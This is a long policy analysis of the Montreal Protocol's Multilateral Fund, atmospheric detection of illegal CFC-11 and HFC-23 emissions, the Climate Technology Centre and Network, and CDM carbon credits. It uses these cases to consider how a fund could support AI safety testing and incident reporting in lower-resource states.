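The first round of HFC plans may not reduce HFC use by much. A country's HFC baseline is its average HFC use in its reference years plus 65% of its old HCFC baseline. Negotiators added the HCFC portion to leave room for companies still switching out of HCFCs. In most cases the reference years were 2020 to 2022, when developing countries were using about 41% of their HCFC baseline, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). The 65% allowance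 was therefore too generous for most of them.

In one extreme case, Botswana's plan sets a 2029 limit on HFC use that is 15% below the country's baseline but 114% above its average use in 2020–2022. Of the 73 plans the committee had approved by December 2025, 61 allow more HFC use in 2029 than in those years. The fund's secretariat acknowledged that almost all the approved plans would appear to harm the climate when measured against countries' latest consumption.

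Whether this counts as failure depends on what would have happened otherwise. Demand for cooling is rising quickly in hot countries, and a plan that slows the growth of HFC use still avoids emissions. But the growth forecasts look unreliable. All eleven countries that submitted new plans in late 2025 predicted steady increases, although five of them used less HFC in 2024 than in the reference years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, total HFC use in developing countries started falling in 2023, so actual use is lower than the plans require.

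Some factories may have to switch chemicals yet again. Some projects now convert factories to HFOs, which have little effect on the climate but belong to a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Several governments want to restrict PFAS, though the treaty's experts object to treating them all as equally harmful. The Environmental Investigation Agency wants the fund to skip HFOs and pay for natural refrigerants such as propane and isobutane. Five early projects that converted refrigeration equipment to these gases also improved its energy efficiency by 10% to 20%, but the gases are flammable and require more expensive compressors.

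### Banned CFC-11 from eastern China

Developing countries had to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. The fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants, and China reported that it had stopped producing CFC-11 before the deadline. According to national reports, world production of the gas was close to zero from 2006.

Air samples from remote sites, however, indicated that CFC-11 emissions had risen. CFC-11 survives for about fifty years in the atmosphere, so once emissions fall, its concentration should drop at a predictable rate. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, to cause that slowdown. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators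 were unlikely to have increased that much all at once, so new production was the more plausible cause.

In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They took frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and used weather models to work out where the air had been before it reached each station. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Too few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to trace the rest.

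Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency had approached Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, said they used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal HCFC alternative, whose supply the treaty was restricting. The fund had mainly checked the plants it had paid to close, but these companies were buying from small illegal ones.

Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. Global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, according to a second study by Montzka and colleagues, *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions During 2018–2019* (2021). Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in *A Decline in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021) that the region's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the level before the illegal production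 began. Up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 may still be in foam there and will leak out over decades. Even so, Park and colleagues think early detection prevented any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The episode is the worst breach in the treaty's history, but it also shows the value of the treaty's science. National reporting and the fund's verification both missed it completely. The stations that detected it happened to be downwind and belonged to research programmes with no enforcement role. Air samples can reveal a banned gas without cooperation from the country that released it, but there is no equivalent way to detect from abroad that a government's AI safety tests are poor or never took place.

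### The HFC-23 gap

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22. One tonne warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required the countries that accept it to destroy as much of this waste as practicable. The fund pays for some of that work, and several plants had earlier earned carbon credits for destroying the gas.

Four developing countries (Argentina, China, India and Mexico) told the fund that they had generated a total of about 2,919 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024. Only China reported releasing any, 938 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency said it was surprised that the other three reported no releases, because recent studies find that appreciable amounts escape even from plants with the best equipment.

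The atmosphere contains far more HFC-23 than these reports suggest. *Emissions of HFC-23 Do Not Reflect Commitments Made Under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), by Adam and colleagues, estimated world emissions of about 14,000 tonnes in 2023. That was down from a peak of 17,300 tonnes in 2019 but still roughly five times what governments had reported for 2021. The estimates for eastern China were also well above China's reports. Other industrial processes release some HFC-23 and could account for part of the difference. Adam and colleagues think this part is small, though very uncertain.

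Here, unlike in the CFC-11 case, the likely sources are a limited number of known factories that are allowed to operate. It is unclear whether their destruction equipment runs as often and works as well as assumed in the reports. Finding out would require measurements at the factories, or at least from a monitoring station nearby.

The parties have been slow to address the gap between measured and reported emissions. It was one of the more contentious issues at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations. In Kigali a year later, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on observations and asked the treaty's scientific panel for more analysis, but neither step obliges a country to explain its figures.

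### The dispute over monitoring stations

After the CFC-11 case, the parties looked for sites for new monitoring stations, since large parts of the world have none that could do what Gosan and Hateruma did. An advisory committee identified ten possible locations in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam said they were interested in hosting a station. In June 2026 the Multilateral Fund's committee opened a funding window for pilot projects, and the European Union was raising €4.5 million and hoped to establish at least three more stations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

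The plan had scientific advice, sites, volunteers and some money, and it looked close to agreement. But at the July 2026 talks in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India stressed that hosting must be voluntary and that the stations must not be used for policing or enforcement. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries would have to consent if a station could detect emissions from their territory. Brazil wanted assurance of long-term funding, and Kenya wanted upgrades to existing sites, including one in East Africa.

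These worries are reasonable. A station needs trained staff, calibrated instruments and a steady budget for decades, so a pilot grant covers only the beginning. The host might also publish data that embarrass a neighbour or one of its own companies, and it would want to know in advance who controls the data and who is liable if they are wrong.

Delegates at the meeting in Kigali discussed governance, financing, data-sharing and liability but reached no decision. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this to disagreement over matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries. Interested countries can still go ahead with pilot projects, but without common rules on data or liability.

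Talks on illegal trade ended in the same way. Canada, the European Union and others had proposed tighter licensing, better checks of import records against export records, and a published list of countries that fail to submit their data. India objected that naming countries could seem punitive, and it and many others wanted the emphasis to be on financial and technical help. Developing countries seem more willing to take money to build a reporting system than to let outsiders check the data.

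### Why small countries pay more

A country that imports 20 tonnes of refrigerant a year needs nearly the same laws and customs training as one that imports 300, so the fund gives countries with low consumption a lump sum for their first HFC plan instead of a payment per kilogram. The *Decision XXXVII/6 Replenishment Task Force Report* (2026), from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), examined one country in each funding bracket to assess what this sum covers. The last column below is the difference between the grant and the fixed costs.

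| Refrigerant used in servicing (tonnes a year) | Grant | Fixed costs | Fixed share | Left for training and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | $135,000 | $47,500 | 35% | $87,500 |
| 15–40 | $145,000 | $58,500 | 40% | $86,500 |
| 40–80 | $158,000 | $60,000 | 38% | $98,000 |
| 80–120 | $170,000 | $94,935 | 56% | $75,065 |
| 120–160 | $180,000 | $112,700 | 63% | $67,300 |
| 160–200 | $190,000 | $116,400 | 61% | $73,600 |
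| 200–300 | $325,000 | $118,800 | 37% | $206,200 |
| 300–360 | $360,000 | $120,100 | 33% | $239,900 |

*First-stage HFC plans in eight sample countries, one per bracket.*

The countries in the middle do worst. The one using 120 to 160 tonnes has less left for training technicians than the one using under 15, although it presumably has many more technicians. This could partly be chance, since there is only one country per bracket. A low fixed cost may also only mean that a very small government did without something it needed. TEAP suspects this, and says the lowest grants are too small for either the basic systems or the training. It warns of plans that achieve little beyond compliance on paper.

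Separate grants for national ozone units help but are modest. TEAP budgets $44.9 million for them in 2027–2029, an average of about $104,000 a year for each of the 144 countries. Since 1991, low-volume consumers have received about $350 million from the fund, compared with $3.7 billion for larger consumers. This split makes sense for removing as many kilograms of controlled substances as possible, but the low-volume consumers' share looks much too small if the aim is a working regulator in every country.

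In July 2026, Cuba proposed that the fund's committee use TEAP's findings when it reviews its cost guidelines in 2028. Grenada, Bahrain and Lesotho agreed. The European Union, Canada and the United States replied that TEAP's report was not meant as a basis for instructions to the committee, and the proposal lapsed. Negotiators did ask TEAP to include a high-end estimate of small countries' needs in its next report.

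A fund for AI testing would run into this problem everywhere, because nearly all its costs would be fixed. A small state needs much the same core team as a large one to test a model they both use.

### The money for 2027–2029

In Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the panel's lowest revised estimate of the need. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets.

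Whether this is generous or stingy depends on whether one looks at the total budget or only at new contributions. The total of $695 million is the fund's second largest, after the $965 million for 2024–2026. But the $360 million in new contributions is the lowest figure since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. Governments approved between $400 million and $526 million in new contributions for every three-year period from 1994 to 2026.

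Congress has halted US contributions, which historically made up about a quarter of the fund's revenue, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. This may explain part of the $166 million drop in new contributions, since the US share of the previous round would have been about $116 million.

In July, donors gave a different reason, which was that the fund had not spent the money it already had. Australia and the United States said that the 2024–2026 budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates lead to large sums being rolled over. The United States accused the panel of pricing "scenarios that are maximalist". The record partly supports the donors. If the $335 million is everything left from the $965 million, the fund used about $630 million in three years, less than it will have for the next three.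 The panel also based its estimates on inflated HFC baselines, which strengthens the donors' case.

Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon answered that their technical and financial needs are growing and that the budget should match the panel's estimate. Developing countries have to end nearly all HCFC use by 2030 while also cutting HFCs, and they have never had to do both at once. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, called in Kigali for an "adequate and predictable" budget and said that licensing, quotas, standards and training turn a treaty commitment into a change in the market, allAfrica reported.

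Unspent money is also weak evidence of low need. Much of the money carried into 2024–2026 was unspent because the pandemic had delayed projects. A government with three people in its ozone unit may badly need help and still be slow to prepare a proposal, hire a consultant and submit verified data. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which wants the fund to spend faster, called the underspending "missed opportunities" and urged the committee to approve more ambitious projects.

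The panel's May figures suggest the budget will be tight. The panel estimated that the HCFC phase-out would cost $451 million to $573 million. Ozone units and other standing costs add $129 million, bringing the total to between $580 million and $702 million. A budget of $695 million would leave at most about $115 million for HFCs, for which the panel's lowest estimate was $702 million.

Actual HCFC costs may well turn out lower, as the donors expect, and some of the HFC work can wait, because the next cut for most developing countries after 2029 is not due until 2035. But waiting moves the cost into the following period, for which the experts already expect a need of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Meanwhile, companies and households will keep buying air conditioners that need HFCs throughout their working lives.

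## What the climate technology transfer mechanisms delivered

The Multilateral Fund pays countries to meet binding limits. The UN climate convention of 1992 also promised developing countries technology, but it set no limits for most of them and did not require any fund to cover the cost. Governments later added a policy committee, a small centre that answers requests, and two large funds with their own rules. A carbon market set up for other reasons moved much more money than the centre.

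### A promise without a price

Article 4 of the convention requires the richest countries to take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate," the transfer of climate technology and know-how. Each government can judge for itself what is practicable and appropriate. The article contains no sum, deadline or list of technologies, so it is very hard to show that a government has broken it.

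Under the same article, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether richer countries supply the money and technology. The Montreal Protocol has a similar clause, but it also sets numerical limits, so the Multilateral Fund's committee can estimate what compliance will cost. Most developing countries had no emissions limit under the climate convention. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added that support "shall be provided" for technology, but did not name a provider or an amount.

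Patents were the hardest part to negotiate. Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, several developing countries wanted easier compulsory licensing, which lets a government authorise local production without the patent holder's consent. The United States and other countries with large technology industries refused, and the 2010 decision that created the Technology Mechanism omits intellectual property.

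UNFCCC's *Report on the second independent review of the effective implementation* (2021), an assessment of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) by the consultants EY, found that some of the people the centre served had expected "technology" to include equipment, but its help consisted of know-how, methods and practices.

### Advice in one place, money in another

A government can begin with a technology needs assessment. A national team picks the sectors that matter most, scores the candidate technologies, identifies what is blocking them (such as an import tariff or a lack of trained installers) and writes an action plan. UNEP has run most of these assessments with money from the Global Environment Facility, the older of the two funds that serve the convention. The newer one, the Green Climate Fund, has paid for some, but very few recently. Countries completed eleven assessments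 with its money in 2022, four in 2023 and one in each of the next two years, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), also by EY. UNEP had changed its priorities, and the fund had begun requiring a national strategy before it would release preparatory money.

An assessment is useful for deciding what to ask for, but nobody has to pay for what is in it.

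The Technology Executive Committee, a group of experts elected by governments, gives policy advice. According to the 2021 review, only 35% of the national officials who answered a separate 2020 UN survey had used the committee's publications to prepare a request to the CTCN, mainly because few people knew about its work. The CTCN can send an expert to help draft a regulation or test whether a project is feasible, but it can't pay for the project itself.

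Governments pledged about $10 billion to the Green Climate Fund for 2020–2023, whereas the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) received about $50 million in cash over the five years to 2025. No standing arrangement gives the CTCN a share of the two funds' money. Each body also deals with a different official in the same country, and the CTCN's contact often works in an environment ministry with little influence over the budget. Reviewers found in both 2021 and 2026 that these officials had too little contact with each other.

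One argument for separating advice from funding is that an adviser who also held the money might recommend whatever its own fund liked to finance. A separate fund can also turn down a bad plan without embarrassing its author. The 2021 reviewers also thought the CTCN filled a gap by taking on projects too small for the development banks. But the split means a country can do everything the CTCN asks, receive a good plan, and then have to start again with another institution that has different forms, priorities and deadlines. Under the Multilateral Fund, the committee that approves a national plan also pays for it.

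### One request, from Tonga

Tonga asked the CTCN to help it write a national energy efficiency master plan. The project is a fair example of the CTCN's work, in which outside experts help small states produce planning documents. Every request goes through the same steps, and officials and reviewers reported the delays described here across all countries.

The request has to come through the national focal point, formally the "national designated entity". By 2021, 133 of the 154 developing countries in the convention had one. A ministry, utility or university brings an idea to the focal point, which checks it against national climate plans and submits it. Most focal points see only one or two ideas a year. Some told EY that they struggled to get data or attention from other ministries, and that people expected allowances for attending meetings. Most said they lacked the money and materials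 to do the job. The CTCN has no mandate to pay them, whereas a national ozone unit has a grant.

CTCN staff then screen the request. EY found in 2021 that they had judged every request eligible. EY took this as a sign that the requests were very good, though it could equally mean that the screen excluded almost nothing. In 2024 the CTCN's board narrowed the types of request that countries can submit. Some of the people EY heard from for the 2026 review called the themes of the CTCN's current work programme "top-down" and said these made it harder to meet a country's specific needs.

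Next, the staff and the country agree on a response plan that sets out the work, the schedule and the budget, normally under $250,000. In 2025 the CTCN had 54 projects at this design stage, 17 requests under review and 62 projects in progress, and it completed 29. At that rate it would take about four years to finish the 116 projects already in design or in progress, even if no new ones arrived.

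The work then goes out to tender among the members of the Network, about 975 companies, universities and other organisations. UNEP hosts the CTCN, so UNEP's procurement rules apply, and EY blames this step most often for delay. A shortage of staff to run the tenders adds to the delay. Focal points complained that they had no say in choosing the consultants. Some of the help reached countries so late that they no longer needed it.

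The service usually consists of workshops, data collection and a report. Some officials were unhappy that consultants worked remotely instead of visiting, and a few were unhappy with subcontractors' poor work. Others found the whole service "too soft" and would have preferred a demonstration project with real equipment.

At the end of a project, the consultants file a closure report that estimates future effects, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided. Tonga's project also got a separate case study of how its plan was developed (Tabrizi, 2019). The 2021 reviewers cite it as evidence of benefits for jobs and energy security, but it can't show whether Tongans later used less electricity. For most CTCN projects, nobody has gone back to check for such results.

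### The third independent review

EY carried out the latest review between September 2025 and August 2026. It covers 2021 to 2025 and draws on documents, 22 detailed interviews and an online survey. The interviewees included three current or former CTCN staff, two donors, five people from funds and development banks, and four national focal points. None came from the local organisations that received help or the Network members that delivered it, so the review captures those groups' views only through the survey.

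The survey's average satisfaction score of 3.2 out of 4 for technical assistance is based on responses from 33 focal points and about 22 beneficiaries, compared with 248 beneficiaries in the 2021 review. People who receive free help and may want more also have some reason to rate it favorably. The score probably rules out widespread anger, but it is weak evidence for anything beyond that.

The CTCN completed 147 assistance projects in the five years, close to its target of 30 a year. In 2025 its projects supported 68 policies, plans, laws and similar documents, against a target of ten. That large a gap suggests the target was probably too low, and the count doesn't show whether governments acted on the documents.

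Training grew fastest, with attendance at CTCN courses rising from 889 people in 2021 to 3,067 in 2025. The number of capacity-building events fell from 26 to 17 over the same period, so average attendance rose from about 34 people to about 180. The comparison is rough because the definitions changed in 2023, but much of the growth seems to have come from larger audiences. A session for 180 people can raise awareness, but it is unlikely to teach many of them to run a programme.

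EY also concluded that the CTCN had shifted towards helping countries adapt to climate change, but the evidence for this is contradictory. In the main text, the share of requests for adaptation rises from 29% in 2021 to 42.5% in 2025, but a table in the annex shows it falling from 49% to 31%.

Only two of the 147 projects covered several countries, one in Latin America in 2022 and one in Africa in 2025. Shared projects ought to save money, and EY recommends more of them where neighbours have similar needs. Five of the eight focal points who answered EY's question about the approach viewed it favourably (63%). One complaint was that the slowest country delays the others. Countries don't seem eager to share projects, and made just two such requests between 2021 and 2024. Proposals to build AI testing through shared regional centres could face the same difficulty, because they would need several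 governments to want the same thing at the same time.

### Few projects reached larger finance

The CTCN's small projects are supposed to lead to larger ones paid for by the funds or private investors, but mostly they haven't. The UNFCCC's 2026 review describes a few exceptions, including a Kenya Commercial Bank project that received preparation money from the Green Climate Fund. The best results came from the Adaptation Fund's innovation accelerator, which was tied to a funder from the start. It supported 25 pilots in 23 countries and gave access to $17 million for expanding such work. Elsewhere, the CTCN's efforts to match countries with technology suppliers and investors typically went no further than an introduction.

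The CTCN's own indicators are more positive. It rates the maturity of its finance pipeline as "limited" in 2021 and "very strong" in 2025. In 2020 it also reported that about $800,000 of assistance had attracted more than $200 million. Such figures usually depend on what project teams expect to raise. When EY surveyed focal points for the 2021 review, only 41% thought the CTCN had helped their countries get other funding.

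Donors, meanwhile, have been giving the CTCN less.

| Year | Cash received | Funds available at year end | Share not earmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12.4 million | $23.1 million | 15% |
| 2021 | $12.1 million | $24.5 million | 16% |
| 2022 | $14.2 million | $27.5 million | 32% |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $20.4 million | 47% |
| 2024 | $4.7 million | $32.5 million | 44% |
| 2025 | $9.8 million | $21.3 million | 51% |

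*The CTCN's income and reserves. Earmarked money comes with a donor's conditions on where or how to spend it.*

Average receipts fell by more than a third, from $12.9 million a year in 2020–2022 to $8.0 million in 2023–2025. EY puts fundraising at 66% of the total for the CTCN's second programme of work, which ran from 2019 to 2022, and sees no improvement on the previous period. The wording is unclear, but it most likely means that the current programme, three years into its five, had raised about two-thirds of what the previous one raised in total.

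EY calls the limited budget the CTCN's central challenge, and most interviewees agreed, but the table suggests that the CTCN also has a problem with spending. At the end of 2025 it had $21.3 million available, more than two years' worth of recent income, and about half of it came without conditions. Some of that money must already be committed to projects in progress. The 2024 figure may also include signed pledges, because the balance rose by $12 million in a year when less than $5 million came in. Still, the CTCN has a long queue despite the money available, so more donations alone would not fix the problem.

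Staffing is probably the link between the two. During the review period the CTCN was often short-staffed, turnover was high, and interim leaders ran it for long stretches. UNIDO helped manage it until 2023, when UNEP took over alone. The change made it clearer who was in charge, but the CTCN lost some of UNIDO's technical specialists and part of its presence in Latin America and Asia.

In April, EY's *Third independent review of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN)* (2026), an interim presentation to the board, called the CTCN "only partially efficient". The August report, which EY had planned to finish after hearing from UNEP and the CTCN, is slightly milder and describes efficiency as gradually improving.

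### Faults that outlasted the reviews

The first review, in 2017, had already found that the CTCN's impact was very hard to measure. It recommended reporting more openly, training focal points regularly and giving them more help with writing requests. The CTCN followed much of this advice. It published its donor agreements, redesigned its monitoring system and held more regional meetings.

The reviewers found much the same weakness in 2021. The indicators meant to measure impact recorded expected emission cuts and funding, and there was no timetable for checking whether either had materialized. EY recommended setting money aside for regular evaluations after projects ended. The CTCN presented a form for these evaluations in 2024 and tested it in 2025. In August 2026 EY found that systematic evaluation was still limited, and its first recommendation was to make post-project evaluations permanent.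 Nine years after the first review, the CTCN cannot show donors what its projects achieved, which is one reason donors hesitate to fund more of them.

The funding problem is just as old. In 2021 UNFCCC reported that the CTCN had missed its core budget target of $10 million a year for three years running. The CTCN had hoped for 20 donors a year and got between five and eight. Over four years it had also spent an average of 25% less than planned, partly because of weak planning. Delays in choosing consultants and poor links with the funds appear in both the 2021 and 2026 reviews. The clearest improvement is that less of the CTCN's money is earmarked, and it can now decide how to use about half of it.

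One finding from 2021 was that some stakeholders thought other funders could have paid for the same projects, and that the CTCN's contribution was to get them started sooner. An earlier start helps a country that would otherwise wait years, but it is a more modest achievement than transferring technology, and it depends on the CTCN being quick.

Most of the recommendations address the CTCN, which can rewrite its forms but can't make governments contribute. Interviewees said governments keep giving it new tasks without extra resources. The countries that would have to act on the reviews have never made a binding commitment to do so.

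### What Antalya decided

According to UNFCCC, the parties to the convention extended the centre's term to the end of 2041 in November 2025 and opened a competition to host it. The following June they agreed to select UNEP as host again, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026). The draft decision UNFCCC published that month gave UNEP an initial five years, with two possible five-year renewals.

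The climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ended without its main political agreement, but it adopted seven decisions on technology. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, judge the most significant to be the one that settled who would host the centre. The third review was a separate agenda item.

A settled host should make it easier for the CTCN to recruit staff and sign long contracts, both of which it needs. But the host is still UNEP, whose procurement rules caused many of the delays. EY had recommended streamlining them, and until that happens a request like Tonga's will probably take about as long as before.

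### The market route

The Clean Development Mechanism, created by the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, relied on private investors. A company that cut emissions through a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it avoided emitting. Rich countries and their companies bought the credits to meet their emissions targets. A UN board approved the methods for calculating the cuts and registered nearly 8,000 projects.

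The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) didn't require technology transfer, but developers could describe any transfer in their project documents, and researchers used these descriptions to measure it. In *The Clean Development Mechanism and the International Diffusion of Technologies* (2008), Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Matthieu Glachant and Yann Ménière found transfer in 279 of 644 projects (43%), which accounted for 84% of the expected emission cuts. In *Analysis of Technology Transfer in CDM Projects* (2009), Stephen Seres, Erik Haites and Kevin Murphy looked at 3,296 registered and proposed projects and found transfer in 36% of them, accounting for 59% of the expected cuts. Both studies found more transfer in larger projects. Seres and colleagues also found that transfer became less common as a country gained experience with a type of project, which could be good news if local firms had learned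 to supply the equipment.

These percentages depend on what developers wrote before their projects had run for long, and developers had reason to make a project sound innovative. They also depend on what counts as a transfer. In *Technology Transfer under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2011), Kasturi Das applied a stricter test to 1,000 projects and found a transfer in 265. In 259 of those, local staff learned only to operate and maintain an imported technology. If the aim is for countries to be able to adapt or build the technology themselves, the scheme delivered very little.

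It also did little for the poorest countries. China and India hosted most of the projects, and Africa only a few percent. Investors looked for large factories with emissions that were cheap to cut, and lower-resource states have few of those.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The cheapest emissions to eliminate were those of HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, because destroying it takes little more than an incinerator. Under the Kyoto rules, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burned one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

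A plant that produces 30 kilograms of waste HFC-23 with every tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22, a rate of 3%, earns 351 credits for burning the waste. At an illustrative price of €10 a credit, that is €3,510, more than the refrigerant would usually have sold for. Michael Wara estimated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. Buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for cuts that cost less than €100 million to make. Nineteen plants supplied about half of all the credits issued in the scheme's early years.

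A plant in this position can make more money by producing more refrigerant than it can sell, or by running its process badly so that it generates more waste gas. Either way, it earns credits for destroying gas that would not otherwise have existed, and buyers use those credits to justify real emissions elsewhere. The extra refrigerant, HCFC-22, also worked against the Multilateral Fund, which was about to pay developing countries to stop making it.

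The scheme's board had foreseen some of this, so only existing plants could earn credits, and only up to their past production levels and a maximum waste rate of 3%. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011) found signs in the monitoring data that these limits had not been enough. Some plants generated less waste in periods when extra waste earned them nothing, and more once they could claim credits again. Other explanations are possible at a single plant, but the timing is hard to explain by chemistry.

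Stronger evidence came from Russia, where a related scheme had looser oversight. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss showed in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015) that every project of this kind increased its waste to unprecedented levels as soon as it could earn more credits by doing so.

Defenders of the scheme reply that regulators caught the problem and fixed it. The board suspended the crediting method in 2010 and reissued it in 2011 with a maximum waste rate of 1%, which would cut the example plant's credits from 351 to 117 per tonne of refrigerant. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. The scheme also led to incinerators being built at plants that had been releasing the gas freely. Miller and colleagues (2010) found from air samples that global HFC-23 emissions fell between 2006 and 2009 as these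 plants began using the incinerators.

This reply is right about the overpayment, but the new waste rate came only after most of the plants had earned credits for years. Once Europe stopped buying the credits, the plants had little reason to keep the incinerators running. China paid its producers to keep destroying the gas for a few years, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy it at their own expense. Global emissions still rose to the 2019 peak. A grant for the incinerators, tied to a legal duty to use them, would have cost a small fraction of the €4.7 billion.

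## What states would commit to and what a fund would pay for

The Multilateral Fund can price its grants because every recipient has a legal limit to meet. No treaty in force obliges states to test AI systems or report the harm those systems cause. An AI safety fund would have to decide what it was paying governments to do before anyone could estimate the cost.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

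DeSombre's *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* calls the ozone treaty "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". Six of the treaty's distinctive features matter for a fund.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | Does it hold for AI? | What a fund could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | Dated limits for every party | No | Write the duty into each grant agreement |
| Measurable quantity | Kilograms of each chemical | Only for developers | Measure how well a national office performs |
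| Known substitute | Other chemicals and methods | No | Pay running costs with no fixed end |
| Few producers | About 15 companies | Partly | Work with the buyers and users of AI |
| Trade leverage | Bans on trade with outsiders | Strong for chips, weak for software | Rely more on benefits than on penalties |
| Shared hazard | Everyone needs the ozone layer | Partly | Share costs according to who benefits |

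Under the ozone treaty, rich and poor countries both have "binding, time-targeted, and measurable commitments", a UN description quoted in the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Most international texts on AI only state principles. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of these texts, notes that the G20's and UNESCO's recommendations have no legal force.

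The nearest thing to a binding treaty is a convention on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the European Union. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and it had 21 signatories by mid-June, but in October *What Does AI Success Look Like?* still described it as awaiting ratification. Even with the convention in force, governments would have to require testing before first use only "where appropriate", and they could choose how to deal with private companies. Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures" instead of applying the convention's rules to them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

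A grant agreement could fill part of the gap, since a government can accept by contract a duty that no treaty imposes. But the penalty for breaking the agreement would be weaker. The government would lose only its next instalment, whereas a country that exceeds an ozone limit must also answer to the other parties to the treaty.

The closest equivalent to a kilogram is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model. Regulators can detect it, count it and deny it to a developer. But Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Any threshold also goes out of date as better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. The bigger problem for this kind of fund is that most lower-resource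 states train no models of that size, so their count would be zero.

Accounts differ on whether the ozone treaty's rules led to substitutes for CFCs or depended on them. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that the rules led to the substitutes. The chemical company DuPont argued for years that alternatives to CFCs were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the treaty. Strict rules might also lead to safer AI designs. But while a chemist can establish what a refrigerant does to ozone, Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

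The lack of a substitute also means that a fund would have to pay for recurring work. A testing team has to start again whenever a developer changes a model, whereas a factory converts only once. If an AI fund adopted the Multilateral Fund's time limit on running costs, it would stop paying while the work continued.

The two cases are more alike in how few producers they have. Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers when the ozone talks began, and the first 46 countries to ratify included all the major producers, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, and most are in the United States and China. However, a finished model is easy to copy and takes far less computing power to run than to build. An agreement among the producing states could therefore cover most new development without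 reaching the copies already in use. Lower-resource states mostly import AI, so a fund would have few producers to convert. Its work would look more like training customs officers and technicians than closing chemical plants.

Trade leverage depends on goods that officials can stop at a border, which include advanced chips but not downloaded models. The states that control the chip trade already restrict it for strategic reasons, so other governments may not believe that a ban is about safety.

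AI hazards are also less widely shared than ozone depletion was. No state gained from a thinner ozone layer, but one government may want an AI capability that alarms another. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on atomic power or aviation. These members do share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. A lower-resource state may care more about a faulty benefits system, which no foreign government has much reason to fix.

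### Four promises a government could make

The cheapest commitment is to name a national contact point, an office that developers and other governments can reach and that has the authority to pass on a warning. The climate centre's poorly funded focal points suggest that a fund would have to pay at least part of a salary. The fund could check that a state had kept its commitment by sending a trial alert and timing the reply.

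A government could also promise to report serious incidents to a shared body within a fixed time. Negotiators would have to define "serious", perhaps by deaths, injuries, large financial losses or the failure of an essential service. The government would then need a law or contract that requires operators to tell it what happened. Public collections already exist, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,000 cases. But a volunteer collection can't require a hospital to hand over its records. A government that reports honestly will look worse than one that reports nothing, so the promise should cover the procedure and the deadline, not the number of incidents.

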